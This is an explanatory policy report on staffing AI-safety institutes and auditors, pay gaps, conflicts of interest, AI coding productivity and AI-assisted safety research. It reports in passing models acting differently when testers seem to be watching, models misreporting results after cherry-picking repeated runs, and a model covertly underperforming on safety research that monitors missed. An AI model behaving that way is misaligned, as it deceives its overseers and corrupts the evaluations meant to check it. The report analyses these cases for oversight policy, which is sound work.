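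Outsiders may also see behaviour that a company's own staff miss. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes tests by the non-profit lab Transluce, which gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but a model might also recognise government testers, so they need the skill to disguise their tests.

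### Staff and budgets

AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million of funding a year. Its staff count is more than double the 50 in McAleese's 2025 count, perhaps because it has hired since then. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute another £120 million in October, nearly two years of its present funding.

The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, does not appear to publish a regular headcount. For 2024, Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on CAISI's predecessor, roughly a ninth of what AISI now receives. CAISI can also borrow expertise from the national laboratories and security agencies, so it can do more than its own budget would pay for.

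The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, by the European Commission's count, but that total includes lawyers, economists and administrators. Unlike AISI, which has no power to block a release, the Office enforces the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. It therefore needs engineers who can challenge a company's technical evidence in a legal dispute, as well as people who can run tests.

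### How far public pay falls short

| Employer | Post | Advertised pay | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Technical staff, junior to most senior | £65,000–£145,000 | 2025 |
| Anthropic, London | Research engineer | About £250,000 or more, plus shares | 2025 |
| US federal government | Any post on the ordinary pay scale | Up to just under $200,000 | 2026 |
| OpenAI | Head of preparedness | $555,000, plus shares | December 2025 |
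| European Commission | Specialist on a temporary contract | Roughly €50,000–€95,000, before allowances | 2025 |

AISI's most senior engineers earn less than 60% of what Anthropic offers in the same city, not counting shares. The OpenAI post is senior, so the pay gap for an ordinary American engineer is smaller than the table shows. European Commission staff pay a low EU tax instead of national income tax, so they keep more of their salaries.

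AISI's pay is already generous for the civil service. Of the £145,000, about £69,000 is base salary and the rest is an allowance for technical skill. Without the allowance, the institute would offer its best engineers little more than a quarter of the company salary.

A lack of money does not fully explain the remaining gap. Paying 100 technical staff £145,000 each would cost £14.5 million, or 22% of AISI's annual funding. Raising them all to £250,000 would cost another £10.5 million. The institute could probably afford that out of the new money, but a minister would have to defend paying dozens of engineers more than the prime minister.

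AISI's recruitment shows that many people will accept lower pay for this work. AISI can offer them access to models before release and a direct route to ministers, which few employers can match. It also widens its search by training people. In an advert for a security engineer, AISI asks for a good engineer "who thinks adversarially" and expects them to build their security knowledge on the job, with a mentor and a training budget. Another advert lists experience of red-teaming and AI alignment among the things strong candidates "may also have", so an engineer without either could reasonably apply.

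### Citizenship, clearance and slow hiring

Most American federal jobs are open only to citizens, and the European Commission normally hires only citizens of EU countries. The American rule excludes many of the leading researchers working in the United States. AISI has invited applicants of any nationality, but everyone it hires must pass a background check. Some posts need a higher security clearance, which usually requires several years' residence in the UK.

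The usual hiring process is also slow. US federal agencies take about 100 days on average to fill a post, long enough for a good engineer to accept another offer. In 2023 the government allowed agencies to hire AI specialists directly, without the usual ranking of candidates. In 2025 it launched the US Tech Force, which recruits about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Private companies can also lend managers to the scheme. Because it covers the whole government, only a few of its recruits are likely to test frontier models.

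Location is less of a problem for AISI than for the others, because London already has many AI researchers. In 2024 AISI also announced an office in San Francisco. The EU AI Office recruits mainly for Brussels, which has far fewer AI companies, and its temporary contracts are unlikely to attract people with permanent offers elsewhere. To fill some of its skill gaps, the Office invited bids in 2025 for about €9 million of technical help over three years, including tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Contractors can start sooner than new officials, but the Office still needs staff who can judge the contractors' work.

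### When staff move between companies and their overseers

Overseers often recruit from the companies they oversee. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before becoming AISI's chief technology officer, and she is now its vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

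METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has attracted more criticism. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead outside investigator of a break-in by OpenAI's agents is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

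People in the field reply that it has always been small and that former company staff are well suited to evaluating models. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows which logs exist, which results a company might leave out of a report, and which colleague to ask. An overseer that hired no one with this experience would depend on the company to explain its own evidence.

Research on other overseers is mixed on whether the prospect of industry jobs makes them lenient. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that movement between American bank regulators and the private sector increased when enforcement was strict, which suggests that banks were paying for knowledge of the rules rather than rewarding leniency.

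The patent study concerns people who might leave for a company, so departures look more worrying than arrivals. A government could require testers to wait a year before joining a company whose models they have tested. That would protect the tests but make recruitment harder, because an engineer who already accepts lower pay would also have to wait a year to take her best next job. A ban on owning shares in the company under test would be less of a burden, and Anthropic lists this among its conditions for independence.

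### Who could audit six companies?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The companies have agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

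The Accord is voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if the auditor had not yet found the staff.

Two of the companies have already chosen outside evaluators. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR's team there has six people. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes them as credible but says they will get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Because METR works for both companies,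 they have at most six outside organizations between them.

Many other firms sell evaluations. Desai's firm, Schellman, audits technology companies, and the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients. But Booz Allen's head of AI told Curi that many evaluations measure only performance and not, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Nobody seems to have counted the firms that could judge whether a frontier model is safe.

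The number of people needed depends on how thorough the audits are. Six teams the size of METR's at Anthropic would take 36 people, and the field could probably supply them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because auditors can't audit a role they don't understand. If each company had 25 roles to match, the six audits would take 150 people, or more than a tenth of the 1,100 to 1,450 technical safety specialists estimated earlier. The new internal teams would recruit from the same group.

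Funding for evaluation is growing faster than the supply of evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including computing, their combined $400 million a year would pay for 800 evaluators. That is more than half of the estimated number of technical specialists, so Accenture would have to train ordinary engineers to fill many of the jobs. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, enough to employ 47 people for three years at the same cost.

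Who pays an auditor also affects how far people will trust the results. METR says it takes no funding from frontier companies, whereas Anthropic is paying Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. An auditor paid from a common fund would have less to lose by criticising one company.

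### No agreed standard for an audit

Auditors of frontier AI have no equivalent of the published rules that accountants use to check a company's books. Desai points out that the Accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. The companies' own minimum standards for their controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor who starts in December will have to agree with the client on what to check, and the client has reason to prefer a narrow scope.

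Existing standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 cover how a company manages risk, but not how its models behave. Desai describes a newer scheme that combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Repeating the tests will mean more work for the same scarce testers.

Standards would also need to settle what auditors may see and publish. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Readers still have to take METR's reasoning partly on trust, however good its staff are. METR was once wary of being called an auditor, and said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not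 meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

An industry body might write the missing rules. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed one that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, who based it on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. One shared body would need fewer specialists than six separate auditors, because the same people could use the same tests on every company's models. But it would answer to the companies unless outsiders controlled its budget and appointments.

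Governments could write the standard instead, and HM Treasury expects AISI to spend part of its new money on developing technical standards. That work would make AISI's engineers more attractive to firms that sell audits. If pay for audit work rises, Accenture can match it, but a public body with a fixed pay scale cannot. The new demand for auditors may therefore draw staff away from the governments that need to check the auditors' work.

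## Does AI that writes code ease the shortage?

AI coding tools ease the shortage of people who can write software, but not yet the shortage of people who can judge whether it works. Engineers at the leading AI companies now produce several times as much code as they did in 2024. Much of that gain is lost before anyone uses the code, because people still have to decide what to build, review the code and take responsibility for it. Employers also seem to be hiring fewer of the beginners who would normally learn to do this work.

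### More code to check

A hypothetical example shows how the two effects oppose each other. Suppose an engineer needs six days to write each new system and four to check it. Ten engineers who each work 200 days a year can deliver 200 systems. If AI cuts the writing to one day, the same team can deliver 400, but it now spends 80% of its time on checking, up from 40%.

Whether the company needs fewer engineers depends on how many systems it wants. If it still wants 200, five engineers are enough. If cheaper software makes it want 500, it needs twelve or thirteen, and any shortage gets worse.

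Systems also need attention after release, as the shop's refund agent did. If each takes two days a year to monitor, 400 new systems will take up 800 of the team's 2,000 working days the following year. The monitoring work will grow until the company starts to retire old systems.

Checking can also become slower. DX (2026), which sells tools for measuring software teams, warns that large batches of changes are harder to review and that reviewers are more likely to approve them without careful review. It found that code had become easier to modify, but developers were less confident that a change would not break a live product. In the example, if checking took six days instead of four, the team could deliver only about 285 systems a year.

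### What happened in trials of coding tools

The early trials are now mostly of historical interest because they tested tools that only suggested the next few lines of code. In 2022, freelancers with GitHub Copilot wrote a small web server about 56% faster than freelancers without it. In later experiments with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%, with larger gains for less experienced staff.

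METR's trial in early 2025 gave a very different result. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR chose at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. Afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask developers how much time they save.

That result is out of date too. In February, METR (2026) reported a repeat trial in which tasks took about 18% less time with AI for developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and about 4% less for new recruits. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. But many developers had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, and these were probably the tasks on which it helped most, so the true gain was probably larger. The tools have also improved since.

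In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared several generations of AI coding tools and found that the large gains in writing code shrank by the time the software was released. They attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra AI is useless without extra human work.

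A standard formula shows what 0.25 implies. Let A be the amount of AI effort and H the amount of human effort, both equal to 1 at the start, and suppose they matter equally:

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If H stays the same, doubling A raises output by 21% and increasing it tenfold raises output by 26%, beyond which more AI adds almost nothing. The equal weights are an assumption, so the exact ceiling is only an illustration, but any elasticity below one implies a ceiling.

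Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. Some of the extra software therefore needs little checking, because hardly anybody uses it. But app marketplaces do not include the systems that companies build for themselves, such as refund agents, which can lose money if they are faulty.

### How much faster do the AI companies work?

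The companies that make these tools are their heaviest users. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generates three-quarters of Google's new code, which human developers review. The share was a quarter in October 2024. According to Winsome Marketing, a blog that summarised Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code a day as they did in 2024.

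Eight times as much code is not eight times as much progress. In a July note, METR (2026) suggested several reasons, including that AI may write longer programs to do the same job. It also suggested that researchers use AI to write a lot of code that nobody would have bothered with before, worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. If all of Anthropic's extra code were of this kind, the value of its output would have risen by between 35% and 140%:

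1 + 7 × 0.05 = 1.35, and 1 + 7 × 0.20 = 2.4

METR, which has since studied Anthropic's progress from inside the company, estimated in November that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

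Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the overall rate of progress would imply a much larger gain for each researcher. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of their product, so tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times as much work. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, therefore estimates a gain of roughly ten times per researcher.

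METR had guessed in its July note that a gain of only about 3.5 times per researcher would be enough to double overall progress. The difference between 3.5 and 10 comes mostly from different assumptions, and Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain. Neither figure means that Anthropic needs fewer researchers, since the company has a stronger reason to compete for the best ones if each achieves more.

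In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI had automated some parts of it. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI may have written most of the code in many of those changes, so the figure better measures how often engineers are needed than how much code they write.

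A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His claim and the October finding could both be true if improvements are getting harder to find, because AI could then be doing a growing share of the work while progress continues at the same pace.

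Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They did well on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. An engineer who costs $500,000 a year costs about $2,000 per working day, so the same money would pay for eleven or twelve engineers that day. A company that spends this much on agents for one researcher evidently finds good researchers harder to get than computing power.

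### Why are young developers losing ground?

Employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% since 2024, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index. In his newsletter, Sivan cites Stanford research that found a fall of the same size between October 2022 and July 2025, so the two figures may be a single estimate with different starting dates. The United States already had fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, according to ADP Research, part of a large payroll company.

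The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from ADP's payroll records, which cover millions of Americans. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, divided occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. If the exposed group had kept pace, it would now be 110% of its original size instead of 89%, so it is 19% smaller than it would have been:

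1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

The shortfall was 15% in July 2025, while experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

The fall has other possible causes. Interest rates rose sharply from 2022, which made it more expensive for companies to expand. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic, so some of the fall could be a return to normal. Both would hurt beginners most, since a company that wants to shrink can stop recruiting.

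Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It also remained when they controlled for each occupation's exposure to interest rates and remote work, and when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations. By November 2022, young workers in jobs exposed to AI had already fallen back to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the end of a boom does not fully explain the later decline.

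These replies are stronger for young workers in general than for developers. A test that leaves out computer occupations cannot show why employers hired fewer young programmers, and over-hiring was probably worst in software. Some of the decline had also already begun by early 2023, when coding tools could do little more than complete a few lines. AI is a more plausible cause of the losses since 2025, when agents became able to write whole programs.

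Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, perhaps because graduates are more common in exposed jobs and the graduate job market is weak overall. Some of the gap appeared before generative AI was in wide use, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The first version of their paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), found a 13% relative decline after allowing for changes at each firm, but in the revised version such estimates depend more on the method of calculation.

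They also distinguish between knowledge that people can learn from a textbook and knowledge that comes from practice. Young people's employment fell in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, while experienced workers' employment rose in occupations that rely on knowledge from practice. A new graduate can write a program that issues refunds, and so can a language model. A senior engineer may also remember that the last refund system failed because the payment company sent the same confirmation twice.

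### Does AI help slow learning?

Beginners who do get jobs may learn less if AI does the difficult parts for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin gave 52 programmers, most of them junior, two tasks that required a Python library they had never used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. On a quiz afterwards, this group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the other group, and the gap was largest on questions about debugging. The AI group finished only slightly sooner, and the difference could have been due to chance.

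The result also depended on how people used the assistant. Those who let it write everything learned little, while those who asked it to explain ideas or the code it had produced did much better. Participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more eager to learn. The quiz came straight after a short exercise and could not measure how a year of such work affects an engineer. Still, the research was done at Anthropic, which sells coding tools and had no commercial reason to want this result.

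An earlier experiment led by Hamsa Bastani, with nearly a thousand school pupils in Turkey, had a similar result. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse in a later exam than those who practised without one. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Employers could take a similar approach by asking beginners to attempt a fix before they consult an agent, and to explain the agent's code before anyone approves it. This would slow beginners down in their first months, which managers may not accept if they hired them to produce code quickly.

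Finding faults is also the most important skill in safe AI engineering. A beginner who has never traced a failure to its cause without help will struggle to review an AI agent's work, and such review is becoming a larger part of the job.

### Fewer beginners now, fewer senior engineers later

If companies hire fewer beginners and teach them less, they will eventually have fewer senior engineers. Suppose an industry has 1,000 senior engineers and a tenth of them leave each year. It keeps the number steady by hiring 125 beginners a year, 100 of whom become senior five years later. If it then cuts junior hiring by a fifth, to 100 a year, only 80 of each year's hires will become senior.

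| Years after the cut | Senior engineers |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 980 |
| 10 | 918 |
| Long run | 800 |

The number of senior engineers does not change for five years, and after a decade it has fallen by only 8%. A manager who looks two or three years ahead would see the savings but none of the loss. Once the loss became obvious, training replacements would take another five years.

The argument fails if AI reduces the need for senior engineers at least as fast as their number falls. It also fails if AI makes training more effective. In the example, if all 100 beginners became senior engineers instead of 80 of them, the cut would do no harm. People can also reach senior posts by other routes. Much of the recent growth in AI work has come from experienced staff who changed jobs, and a programmer can gain experience at a small firm or on open-source projects.

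Payroll data could settle much of this by the early 2030s. If the argument is right, there will be unusually few engineers in their late twenties and early thirties, and pay for those with five to ten years' experience will rise faster than for comparable workers. If the group is small but its pay does not rise faster, employers can probably manage without the missing engineers. If the group is its usual size, beginners will have found another way into the profession. So far, Brynjolfsson and colleagues have found changes mainly in employment and hardly any in base pay.

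### Can AI supply the missing safety researchers?

An AI that could do research would help safety teams clear their backlog of experiments. Winsome Marketing reports that Anthropic's Claude completed an open-ended safety research project in April 2026, proposing hypotheses and running experiments without step-by-step human instructions.

AI models have done worse on more demanding tests. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a way to improve a language model after its main training. The test did not concern safety, but safety research needs many of the same skills. Epoch AI, the research group that ran the test, used a recent human invention that neither model had seen as the standard for comparison. It gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

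OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement that the human method had produced, mostly by copying older techniques. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data did better but still did not match it, so the difficulty lay in carrying out ideas as well as in coming up with them.

Both models also exaggerated their success. They repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, which can look like a discovery. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye conclude that a person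 would have to check all of the AI's research carefully.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both sets of results. Models do better on more routine work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested them on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and the best two models scored 65% on average.

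A model may also do worse on safety work. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models did poorer work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this. A safety team therefore cannot assume that a model that performs well on ordinary programming will make the same effort on safety research.

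### Why checking limits the gain

Unreliable help is still worth having when mistakes are easy to spot. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, an agent gets it right 80% of the time, and a person who finds a mistake has to do the task again from scratch. The expected human time is

time to check + 20% × 10 hours

Checking a piece of code with good automatic tests might take half an hour, so the total is 2.5 hours and the agent makes the person four times as productive. Checking an experiment on whether a model deceives its testers might take seven hours, because someone has to read the transcripts, look for discarded runs and repeat the main result. The total is then nine hours, a saving of only 10%. If the agent were right 60% of the time, the total would be eleven hours, and the researcher would finish sooner working alone.

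This assumes that checking always finds the mistakes. If it misses half of them, ten of every 90 results that the team accepts will be wrong. In ordinary software, people notice many such errors when a program crashes or a customer complains. But a false finding that a method detects deception may go unnoticed until a model deceives someone who relies on the method, and by then other researchers may have built on the finding.

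Supervision may remain scarce even if agents become cheap, because checking their work takes judgement. A senior researcher who spends 20 hours a week reviewing experiments, at seven hours each, can review about three a week, however many agents she has. Several of the people who described hiring at safety teams also expected automation to favour senior staff. A second model could do some of the reviewing, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

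The same obstacle could leave safety research further behind work on making models more capable. A company can often tell from benchmark scores whether a new training method works, and METR measured Anthropic's acceleration on this kind of well-specified task. No such score shows whether a model would behave well when nobody was watching. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

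AI already helps with safety work that is easy to verify. An agent can write the software for an evaluation or search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and a person can confirm a successful attack in minutes. A failed search is much weaker evidence, since the agent may have searched badly or not really tried. Owen and Bye add that models have improved exceptionally fast, so they may soon need less checking on other tasks too.

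Until then, safety teams could have some of their many junior applicants check agents' work. A beginner who repeats an agent's experiment from its raw data and finds a hidden run or a mislabelled chart saves a senior researcher several hours. Someone would still need to review her first few attempts, but she would learn to recognise a bad result, which is much of what teams now look for in experienced people.
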